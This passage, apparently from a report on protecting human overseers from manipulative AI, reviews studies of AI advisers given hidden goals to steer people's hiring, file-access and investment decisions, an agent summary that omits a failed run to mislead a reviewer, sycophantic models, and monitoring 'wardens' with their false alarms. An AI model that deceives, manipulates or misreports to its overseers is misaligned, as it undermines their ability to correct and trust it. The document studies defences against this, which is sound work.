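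The detector in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues did much better, probably because the manipulation was easier to spot. The chatbot there might claim to remember the smell of bread, whereas Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtler after early users found it too obvious. Software may therefore be least reliable at detecting subtle manipulation, which reviewers are also most likely to miss.

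The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages from DISARM users, including those sent before the first warning. Users offered no resistance in 40.5% of these messages, disputed the content of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Users who more often went along with the chatbot moved further towards its goal (r = 0.28), and those who more often disputed the content moved slightly less (r = −0.13). This fits Tomaino's view that arguing protects people, but people who found the chatbot convincing would also have had less reason to argue.

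### A second AI as adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) studied 120 people in conversation with a language model. About half had a warden, a second model that read the conversation and could send the user private advice after each reply. The warden could not block the first model or see its private reasoning.

Each person made four decisions with an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which files a coding agent could access, which business strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of the four decisions, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. The hidden goals included getting the weaker candidate hired and selling a fund with a high broker fee.

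The manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Their success rate fell by between 38 and 45 percentage points for files, strategy and investment, but by only 19 points for hiring, a drop that could have been due to chance.

Half of the advisers were honest, so the researchers could also measure the harm from false alarms. Participants with honest advisers made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated sound advice about expected returns as manipulation.

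Some of these errors did little damage. When the warden made people wary of giving the honest coding agent access to a folder, they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading only the files it needed. That may be the better decision for an overseer even when the agent is honest.

Greater suspicion alone probably cannot explain these results. Participants resisted manipulative advisers 35% of the time without a warden and 70% with one. If they rejected 20% of honest advice without a warden, a lower threshold for rejecting any advice, large enough to double their resistance, would have raised that figure to about 53%, an increase of 33 points rather than the observed 8.6. People with a warden therefore seem to have been better at telling manipulative advice from honest advice, but some of that improvement came from the warden's own judgments, and they might not keep it on their own.

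The value of a warden depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose an AI system manipulates reviewers in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and the effects are the same as in the experiment. The warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions and cause about 82. If all mistakes were equally serious, the warden would do more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five was manipulative. An employer might still want one if a manipulated decision could be disastrous and a wrongly rejected suggestion would cause an hour's delay.

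The warden in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the adviser it monitored. In simulations where language models played the user, even wardens much weaker than the adviser cut the adviser's success by an average of 21 points. This could help employers, who may have no trusted model as capable as the one under review.

Simulated users, however, are an unreliable substitute for people. The manipulative advisers succeeded in about a third of the simulations but in nearly two-thirds of conversations with people, though the range of scenarios and models also differed. In Fan and colleagues' malicious scenario, simulation instead overestimated the AI's success. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o could get money from another AI model up to 57% of the time, but it succeeded with only 32.4% of the people who had watched the history video. An employer will have to test training or a warden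 on actual reviewers to learn whether it protects them.

### Resistance, correct decisions and real overseers

The experiments on these five systems measured different things, so their results cannot be ranked by size.

| System | Did people also deal with honest AI? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| LLMimic | Yes, in the charity scenario | Refusing to pay, or not choosing the promoted hotel |
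| MindFort | Not in the test, which used a written attack | Staying certain of a true claim |
| AI Watchdog | Some replies had no planned dark pattern | Declining suggestions that came with a dark pattern |
| DISARM | No | Moving less towards the chatbot's goal |
| LLM Wardens | Yes, in half of the conversations | Avoiding the manipulative adviser's goal, and deciding correctly with an honest one |

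Only the warden experiment scored whether people accepted persuasion when they should and resisted it when they should. The LLMimic experiment included an honest request but counted refusing it as success. AI Watchdog's hotel choice and MindFort's health claims had better and worse answers, but participants only had to resist persuasion.

None of these experiments used working overseers. The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and most were making everyday choices about money, travel or health. The file-access task comes closest to overseeing an AI agent. The Boston Consulting Group employees were professionals checking a model's work, but that finding is about how the model responded to them, not whether training would have helped.

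### Choosing between training and live help

Training takes up a reviewer's time once, or occasionally if it needs repeating, and then works with any AI system and any software. Live help has to run in every conversation and needs access to the text, which may be confidential. DISARM also needed the chatbot's private plan, and a system trying to deceive its reviewers might not write an honest one.

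Live help also gives reviewers another AI system to trust. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, even though it sometimes turned them away from good advice. Reviewers who rely too heavily on the first system may do the same with the second. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the monitor should be independent of the company that provides the chatbot, and they used a model that could eventually run on the user's own computer. Wachowiak and colleagues used two Google models, which may share some blind spots.

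Training requires reviewers to trust whoever wrote the course, but they can read the material and discuss it with colleagues beforehand. A reviewer who gets a warning during a conversation has to judge it on the spot.

Live help is easier to adapt to new tactics than training is, because an employer can update one detector for everyone, while an outdated course means retraining every reviewer. But reviewers lose the help if the software fails or if they talk to an AI system somewhere it does not run. None of the experiments with live help included a later conversation without it, so they could not show whether people had learned anything from it. Repeated warnings might teach some reviewers the tactics, while others might stop looking for them because the software does it.

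Training and warnings could also be combined, with a course that teaches reviewers what the warnings mean and how often they are wrong. None of these experiments tested this. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the people who saw live warnings had not been briefed on dark patterns, so the experiment could not show whether a briefing makes the warnings more useful or merely repeats them.

Neither form of help supplies evidence that is missing from the conversation. In the earlier example, a warden that read only Summary B would miss the omitted run, as the reviewer did. It would need access to the agent's log to find the run.

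## How long the protection lasts

A reviewer who takes a course in January may not see a seriously misleading output until March. Training, unlike live warnings, depends on what the reviewer still remembers by then. Most inoculation experiments test people within minutes of the lesson. The few that wait longer usually find that much of the effect disappears within days or weeks.

### Five experiments over a month

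*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this question. Its five experiments tested three lessons (a text, a game and a video) on 11,759 Americans. The table gives each lesson's advantage over a control group, in standard deviations. Boosters came about ten days after the lesson.

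| Lesson | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language (final experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text warned people about a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about global warming. They later read the petition and estimated what share of climate scientists believe humans are causing the warming. The text had already told them about the scientific consensus, so their estimates partly measured whether they remembered it.

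This was issue-based inoculation, and people faced the attack they had prepared for. Maertens and colleagues suggest that such specific lessons last longer because they are easier to remember and the attack is easier to recognise. Reviewers mostly need broader lessons, which may not protect them for as long.

After nine days, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of *Bad News* ran from almost exactly zero to 0.50, so the effect may have vanished or still been substantial. The researchers had planned for 220 people per group but ended up with about 135, because many didn't return. They also analysed only ratings of misleading posts, so even the large effect on the first day could have been greater suspicion of posts in general.

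### When the test is part of the treatment

Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that videos can remain effective for a month, but in their discussion they write that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks unless people had a booster.

The two statements are probably based on different experiments. In the third experiment, each person judged social media posts only once, either right after the video or two weeks later. In the fifth, everyone judged posts right after the video and again 29 days later. The first round of judging let them practise what they had just learned, and the researchers count this kind of quiz as a booster.

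Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, compared people who judged posts immediately after watching an inoculation video and again 48 hours later with people who judged posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, those who had taken the immediate test were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), while those who had not were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment found much the same for a game, along with evidence that the immediate test worked by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

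Studies that test the same people repeatedly may therefore make inoculation look more durable than it would be for someone who watched a video and went back to work. An employer can use the same effect by ending a course with ten outputs to judge, which would take each reviewer a few minutes and may do more to make the protection last than a longer lesson would. In the third experiment by Maertens and colleagues, a 30-second version of the video worked as well as one lasting nearly two minutes.

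### Memory, motivation and boosters

Maertens and colleagues propose a memory-motivation model in place of McGuire's emphasis on threat. In this model, motivation helps people learn the lesson, but how long they stay protected depends mainly on how much of it they remember.

To test the model, the researchers asked people 12 factual questions about the lesson and how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. This alone is weak evidence, because people who remember a video well may also be more attentive when they judge posts.

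The boosters provide a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. In the final experiment, people who had seen the video were shown one of four things about nine days later: an unrelated video, the same video again, a threat booster or a memory booster. The threat booster used emotional music and warned about manipulation without explaining how it works. The memory booster explained the tactic again, without the music or the warning.

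After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 with no booster, 0.26 with the threat booster and 0.44 with the memory booster. The threat booster also failed to make people feel more motivated. A monthly email that warns reviewers about the dangers of deceptive AI but doesn't remind them what to look for would probably have little effect.

One result does not fit the model well. People who saw the original video twice remembered slightly more of it than people who had the memory booster, yet their protection was only 0.25. If protection depended only on memory, repeating the video should have worked at least as well as the booster. People may have paid less attention to a video they had already seen, or the factual questions may not have measured what the booster improved.

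The loss of protection resembles the forgetting curve that Hermann Ebbinghaus first described in 1885, in which people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The text's effect roughly halved in eight days. If it had kept halving at that rate, it would have been about 0.07 after 29 days, but the researchers measured 0.28. The confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.47, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

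McGuire, by contrast, expected protection against new arguments to grow at first. The text experiment does not rule this out, because it used the same petition in the lesson and the attack. But the game and video experiments tested people on posts they had not seen in the lesson, and found no sign of growth either. A reviewer is therefore probably best prepared on the day of the course.

If forgetting is fastest at the start, the first booster should come within days, and later ones can be spaced further apart as each repetition strengthens the memory. A schedule might place boosters after three days, two weeks, two months and six months. This is a guess based on general memory research. Maertens and colleagues tested only one booster, at one time, and for the text, the difference between people with and without it could have been due to chance.

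Doing more practice within a week may not help much. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, had people in China sort true news from false, with an explanation after each false item. A single session with 12 items improved people's judgement, and they were still better a week later. A game with 12 items a day for five days also improved judgement, but a week later the players were no longer reliably better than at the start. The game experiment had only 167 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

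### Two follow-ups outside the laboratory

The Instagram study by van der Linden and colleagues, described earlier, seems to show much longer protection. Five months after the 19-second video, the researchers asked users the quiz question again, and 66% of the video group answered correctly, compared with 44% of the comparison group. The 22-percentage-point gap was as large as it had been in the first days.

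It would be surprising if a 19-second advertisement's effect did not fade at all in five months, since Capewell and colleagues found that a video's effect was gone after two days without a test. The researchers who tested the advertisement suggest that its effect could last because a single tactic is easy to remember. But the viewers in the video group selected themselves, so they may already have been better at such questions, and that difference would not fade. The people who answered in July were probably not those who answered in February, so the study cannot show whether anyone remembered the lesson.

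Just before the 2024 US presidential election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 5,432 registered voters to receive either prebunking about election rumours or neutral material, as an article or in conversation with a chatbot (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*). The rumours were that non-citizens were voting and that dead people were on the voter rolls. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours.

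Prebunking immediately lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When 4,385 of the voters answered again in the week after the vote, the difference was 0.20. About 60% of this small effect remained after one to three weeks. Everyone had answered the same questions right after the prebunking, which may have helped preserve the effect.

Prebunking also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points, but after the vote the gain was only 0.08, which could have been chance. Linegar and colleagues attribute the drop to the election result, because Republicans became much more confident once their candidate had won. Similarly, several weeks of good work from an AI system might raise a reviewer's trust in it by far more than a training course had lowered it.

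### Training staff against phishing

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who clicks. These exercises are the closest workplace parallel to training reviewers, because employees must notice a rare deceptive message among many ordinary ones while thinking about something else.

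*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Each employee received one imitation phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, drawn from a set of ten. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a static or interactive training page, with either generic advice or advice about the email they had just clicked.

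| Training page | Average click rate | Training sessions completed | Median time on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 13.8% | | |
| Generic, static | 12.2% | 32.6% | 7 seconds |
| Generic, interactive | 11.9% | 15.6% | 0 seconds |
| About the email, static | 12.0% | 24.2% | 10 seconds |
| About the email, interactive | 12.1% | 23.5% | 6 seconds |

The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, on an average that gives each of the ten emails equal weight. The type of training made almost no difference. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

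The gain is small partly because such programmes show employees a training page only after they click on an email. In a typical month about 10% clicked, so many people in the training groups had not yet had any training. Those who did see a page usually closed it within seconds. People who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who left it unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a static page brought no such advantage.

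Employees also had to take a longer security course every year. Because they had joined at different times, some had finished it days before an imitation email arrived and others many months before. Recently trained employees did not click less than the others, as would be expected if the course worked and then wore off. Ho and colleagues conclude that the course gave no significant protection. The result would also fit a course with lasting effects, since there was no group that had never taken it. In either case, repeating the course every year seems to add little.

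Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, the company that supplied the yearly course, defends phishing training in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* He admits to a bias, but argues that such studies do not follow the company's recommended training, which includes tests at least once a month. He reports that click rates among KnowBe4's customers fall from more than 30% to under 5%.

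UC San Diego Health did send test emails about once a month, though, and its results show why falling click rates prove little without a control group. An employer's click rate could fall from 30% to under 5% just because it replaced the vacation email with the password one. The same caution applies to *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports that susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months among more than 1,300 employees who received regular tests and immediate feedback.

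Results from a German study are more hopeful. Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed employees of a state surveying office after a classroom tutorial. The employees had to sort phishing emails from legitimate ones, so suspicion alone would not have produced a good score. Four months after the tutorial they still did better than before it, but by six months they no longer did. The researchers then tried four kinds of reminder. A video and a set of interactive examples worked best, and their benefit lasted at least another six months.

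These results can be reconciled with those from San Diego, because the German employees knew they were looking for phishing, while the hospital's employees were doing their jobs. People may keep a skill for months and still not use it when nothing reminds them to. In a meta-analysis of 69 studies of security training, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) found a large effect on knowledge and attitudes (d = 1.02) but a smaller effect on behaviour (d = 0.36) that could have been due to chance.

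An experiment by Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. Training pages reduced later clicks slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. Unlike these emails, the threat booster failed, perhaps because people who saw it were later asked how manipulative each post was. For that task, they needed to know what to look for more than they needed a reminder to look.

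Some employees keep clicking on phishing emails regardless of training. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, not an effect of the earlier click.

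Even after allowing for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page made a person between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. The increase was larger when the next email used similar cues, although a useful lesson should make people less likely to click on such emails. They suspect people learn that clicking has no consequences. Pages that encouraged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger.

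### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Real attacks are rarer than test emails might suggest. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its defences were 99.9% successful, about 15,000 malicious emails could get through. Each of its roughly 23,000 employees would then receive, on average, fewer than one malicious email a month, among roughly 650 emails.

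Long gaps between attacks could weaken protection in two ways. First, people may forget what they learned because they get no practice. Reinheimer and colleagues mention this risk, though they did not vary how often attacks came. Second, people who rarely find anything wrong start to expect that nothing is wrong, so they miss more of the targets that do appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is a familiar concern in baggage and cancer screening.

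Signal detection theory shows why this drift can be reasonable. The threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is:

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

Here p is the share of outputs that are misleading. For the untrained reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.10 and one misleading output in twenty, the formula gives a c of about 2.7 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A reviewer who used this threshold to make as few mistakes as possible would accept almost everything and catch fewer than 2% of misleading outputs.

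Employers normally care much more about missed errors than about false alarms. But reviewers get complaints about false alarms straight away, and may never hear about the errors they missed. Their threshold for flagging an error could therefore rise for months without anyone noticing, even if they remembered every tactic from the course.

### One misleading output a month

Suppose a reviewer judges 20 outputs a day, or 400 in four weeks, and one of the 400 is misleading. With the same gain in d′ as in the earlier example, a course raises the reviewer's chance of catching it from 60% to 66%. If this gain fades as fast as the effect of the text about climate science, the chance will be about 63% after eight days and 62% after 29.

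The reviewer meets about 13 misleading outputs a year. If the gain never faded, the reviewer would catch one extra error roughly every 16 months, or one about every three and a half years with the gain at its 29-day level. These figures assume that the reviewer's threshold, c, stays the same. An increase in c of only about 0.06 would cancel the smaller gain, lowering the share of errors caught from 62% back to 60%.

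Planting misleading outputs could help with both problems. If an employer adds one a week, the number a reviewer meets in four weeks rises from one to five, or about one in 80 outputs. Each one gives the reviewer practice and a reason to keep looking. Phishing tests use the same idea and have achieved little, so the plants need careful design. The employer should give feedback to everyone, including reviewers who caught the error, and set aside paid time to read it. The planted errors should also vary, or reviewers will learn to recognize the plants. If a reviewer accepts a planted output, the employer would need to remove it before anyone acts on it.

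The results would also show which reviewers miss the most. If differences between reviewers are as persistent as those between the university employees, moving some reviewers to other work or having a second person check their decisions may help more than another booster.

An employer can also make the task depend less on memory. If the review software displays "How many runs does the log show?" beside every summary, the reviewer does not have to remember a three-month-old lesson on selective reporting. People learn to click past such questions, much as the hospital's employees closed their training pages, so the software should require the reviewer to enter the number and then check it against the log.

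## What expertise and familiarity change

An overseer may be an expert, unlike most participants in inoculation research. Expertise could make inoculation more useful, because an expert who becomes suspicious of an output can work out whether it is wrong. But inoculation could also add little if experts already notice the errors or are too confident to learn from it.

The word "expertise" covers three kinds of knowledge that don't always go together. Subject knowledge lets a radiologist recognise a tumour on a scan. Knowledge of AI includes knowing how language models work and where they tend to fail. Knowledge of persuasion means recognising how someone is trying to influence you, which is what inoculation teaches. A machine-learning engineer may understand language models very well but know nothing about tumours.

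### Knowledge of the subject

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
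|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread most of those mammograms. When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups performed almost equally well. An employer who tested reviewers only on correct AI output would therefore see little of the benefit of experience.

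Other medical studies have found similar but less dramatic results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Two of these found that experts followed wrong AI advice less often than non-experts did. Ten examined how much clinicians followed AI advice in general. Five of those found that experts followed it less, and the other five found no clear relationship.

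People can follow AI advice less often without getting better at telling when it is wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* suggests that experience does improve this judgement. Physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with help from a supposed AI system that was right 86% of the time. Students were the most likely to accept its wrong diagnoses, and also the most likely to stick with their own wrong diagnosis when it was right. The least experienced physicians came next on both. Experience seems to have reduced both mistakes, as it would if it helped people tell when the AI was right.

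In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessed recorded videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, with and without help from AI. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had also suggested, and less likely to fix a wrong diagnosis after a correct suggestion. Experts may also be slow to learn from a system's mistakes, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

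Given these results, training could help experts considerably. But the wrong suggestions in the mammogram study were ratings with no argument, so radiologists taught to recognize manipulation tactics would have found none.

### Beliefs a reviewer already holds

People who know a subject also have opinions about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) examines how such opinions affect people's judgements of whether what AI systems tell them is true. Half of the study's 68 American participants held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptical of those views. Participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones", which experts had checked against journal articles.

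In half of the 896 sessions, the judge questioned one GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side. In the other half, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. Judges recorded an answer before and after the conversation.

| Judges' views | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% to 55.9% | 64.2% to 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% to 64.3% | 62.0% to 69.0% |

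Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, though they had started slightly ahead of the sceptics. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptical judges in 60.9%. When the judge was wrong and the adviser was right, 77.5% of mainstream judges and 72.1% of sceptical ones changed their minds.

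In these disagreements, d′ was about 0.5 for the mainstream judges and about 0.9 for the sceptical judges. With so few sessions, this difference could be due to chance, and so could the overall difference in accuracy between the two groups after they talked to an adviser. If the difference is real, one possible explanation is that people who accept mainstream science are more willing to believe an adviser who cites research.

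Broadly correct views about a subject did not protect people against a specific false claim about it. A reviewer who knows that a software library is generally reliable could be just as easy to mislead about one of its functions.

Confidence did offer some protection against being misled, but it may also make experts harder to correct. After talking to a single adviser, judges who had been very sure of a right answer gave it up in 26.7% of cases, compared with 40.7% for judges who had been unsure. The confident judges also gave up wrong answers less often (41.9% compared with 53.6%), though Rahman and colleagues had too few cases to rule out chance for this second difference.

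The advisers and debaters mostly argued by citing conflicting evidence. They rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to the judge's feelings, so a course on emotional manipulation would have helped these judges little.

### Knowledge of AI

Many employers respond to the risk of AI errors by teaching staff about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

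Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning.

Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given a set with altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, their first choice was right in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors.

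Consulting the model was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted it, so the average presumably understates the harm to those who relied on its advice.

Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians immune. But the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. The comparison also overstates how much the wrong recommendations misled the physicians, because a physician who spotted and ignored every one would still have had to solve three cases unaided, while the other group had correct advice for all six.

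Other evidence on AI knowledge is mixed. Of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one found that knowledge of AI made no difference to clinicians' performance and another found that it worsened performance. In the LLMimic experiment, participants' own ratings of their AI knowledge did not predict who resisted the chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. However, a 2025 study it cites found that a short AI-literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

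The benefit of training may depend on which mistake it targets. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Participants' mistakes spread into the model's replies, which made both its advice and the participants' final answers worse. Training participants in AI literacy and prompting made the model copy their wrong rankings less often, which improved its advice, but mistakes from earlier in the conversation still spread into its replies.

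A reviewer who discusses an output with the system that wrote it runs the same risk. If the reviewer mentions a mistaken assumption early on, the system may build on it, and the reviewer may mistake this for independent confirmation. A reviewer who knows that models are sycophantic has a reason to ask neutral questions, but still needs subject knowledge to notice that the assumption was wrong.

### Showing experts that they can be fooled

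People who think manipulation only works on others have little reason to pay attention to a lesson about it. *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments that tested a way to overcome this problem, using advertisements that relied on authority figures. The training taught people to tell legitimate uses of authority from illegitimate ones.

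In the first experiment, trained participants found advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate ones more persuasive. General suspicion would have made both less persuasive. In the second experiment, the resistance extended to advertisements participants had not seen in training, lasted over time and appeared outside the laboratory.

In the third experiment, Sagarin and colleagues also showed participants that they themselves had fallen for a deceptive advertisement, and this produced the most resistance. The researchers conclude that such training works best when people believe both that the source is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that they are personally vulnerable.

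This method looks well suited to confident experts. An employer that already plants misleading outputs in the review queue could start the course with one the expert had approved. A senior engineer who had accepted Summary B from the earlier example would see the log with the missing fifth run, and then learn to compare every summary with its log. A statistic about how often other engineers miss misleading summaries would be easier to dismiss.

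Phishing tests also show people that they have been fooled, and the tests have achieved little, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach. But most of the hospital employees closed the training page within seconds, so many probably never took in what had happened. A private conversation about one output the overseer approved would be harder to skip.

The demonstration could also lead an expert who has just missed an error to doubt sound output, or to lose confidence and defer to the AI system more. The advertisements in the experiments used authority either legitimately or illegitimately, and people could learn to tell the difference. An expert who learns only that they can be fooled has no such distinction to apply, so the employer should always pair the demonstration with a way of finding the error.

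### A briefing on persuasion strategies

The most direct evidence on whether knowledge of persuasion helps more on unfamiliar subjects comes from *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026). The team started with 214,646 claims in 51 languages that fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed the persuasion tactics in each claim, two researchers merged these into 48 strategies, and the team then sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims.

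The resulting "playbook" describes how common each group of strategies is and which groups tend to occur together, such as conspiracy theories and appeals to fear. Only 4.3% of the claims were true, so it mostly describes false and misleading material. It does not show whether true statements use the same strategies less often, and accurate news reports also routinely cite authorities.

The full briefing therefore ended with a reminder that a persuasion strategy shows how someone communicates a claim, and doesn't make the claim false. The researchers tested the briefing on 749 American adults, who were each in one of five conditions. In two of them, people read about the 13 groups of strategies and practised spotting them in three claims, with feedback, but only one of the two ended with the reminder. The other participants got only the reminder, only a prompt to think about accuracy, or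 nothing.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims. All the claims were about recent events, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. The true ones came from news outlets and official sources, and GPT-4o wrote the false ones. The main measure was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims.

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could have been due to chance (p = .39 after correction for multiple tests). The effect was larger for claims people rated as unfamiliar, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% CI 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points (−0.43 to 0.50) for familiar claims. The accuracy prompt had almost no effect for unfamiliar claims.

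Belief in true claims averaged 5.08 with or without the full briefing. This is well below the top of the scale, so it could have fallen if people had simply become more suspicious. Belief in false claims fell from 3.03 to 2.80, which is a small improvement but a better result than most studies of *Bad News* have produced.

These results call for caution. Participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which might have changed how familiar the topics seemed. About 15% of people in the two groups that studied the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, so those who finished may have been more motivated. The full briefing added nearly seven minutes to the typical session, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time and effort.

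The choice of false claims is a bigger problem. GPT-4o wrote four-fifths of them using a list of persuasion strategies from the same analysis, so participants were rating claims written to contain the strategies they had just studied. Even so, people with the full briefing named a taught strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3% for people without a briefing. Either they noticed the strategies without mentioning them, or something else in the briefing helped.

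Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the claims as 50 simulated Americans. The table shows the gap between ratings of true and false claims. The figures for the models cover only false claims that the model reported having no factual basis to judge.

| Briefing | People, all claims | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
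| None | 2.05 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy prompt | 2.17 | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Reminder only | 1.96 | 0.41 | 1.29 |
| Strategies only | 2.15 | 1.30 | 0.44 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.28 | 1.66 | 1.96 |

Without the reminder, learning the strategies made Gemini worse at the task. Its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims stayed at 4.38. With the reminder, the same lesson more than doubled the original gap between the two ratings. People showed no such harm from learning the strategies alone, but the reminder is short and seems worth including in any course.

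Across all claims, the full briefing helped GPT-4o-mini more than five times as much as it helped people (1.29 points compared with 0.23). An employer could therefore give such a briefing to a monitoring model as well as to the reviewers. Both models are small and old, and a newer one might already have learned most of the playbook.

In a further test with simulated evaluators, the researchers gave the playbook to the model that wrote false claims. The average believability of its claims rose from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7. Evaluators with the full briefing rated those same claims 2.36. Because every claim was false, the test could not show whether briefed evaluators would also have doubted true ones.

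### Suspicion without the means to check

The result on unfamiliar claims is good news for the oversight of very capable AI systems. As these systems take on research and engineering that few people can follow, their overseers will more often have to judge unfamiliar claims. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who lack facts rely more on how a claim is presented. If so, teaching overseers about presentation should help most with these claims.

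But "unfamiliar" in this experiment meant a news topic the participant had heard little about. Anyone can form some idea of whether a story about the Olympics is plausible, but a reviewer who cannot follow a proof may have no idea whether it is correct. A false step in a proof can mislead that reviewer without any appeal to fear or authority. The experiment also did not test people who knew the facts, so the small effect on familiar claims is weak evidence about experts.

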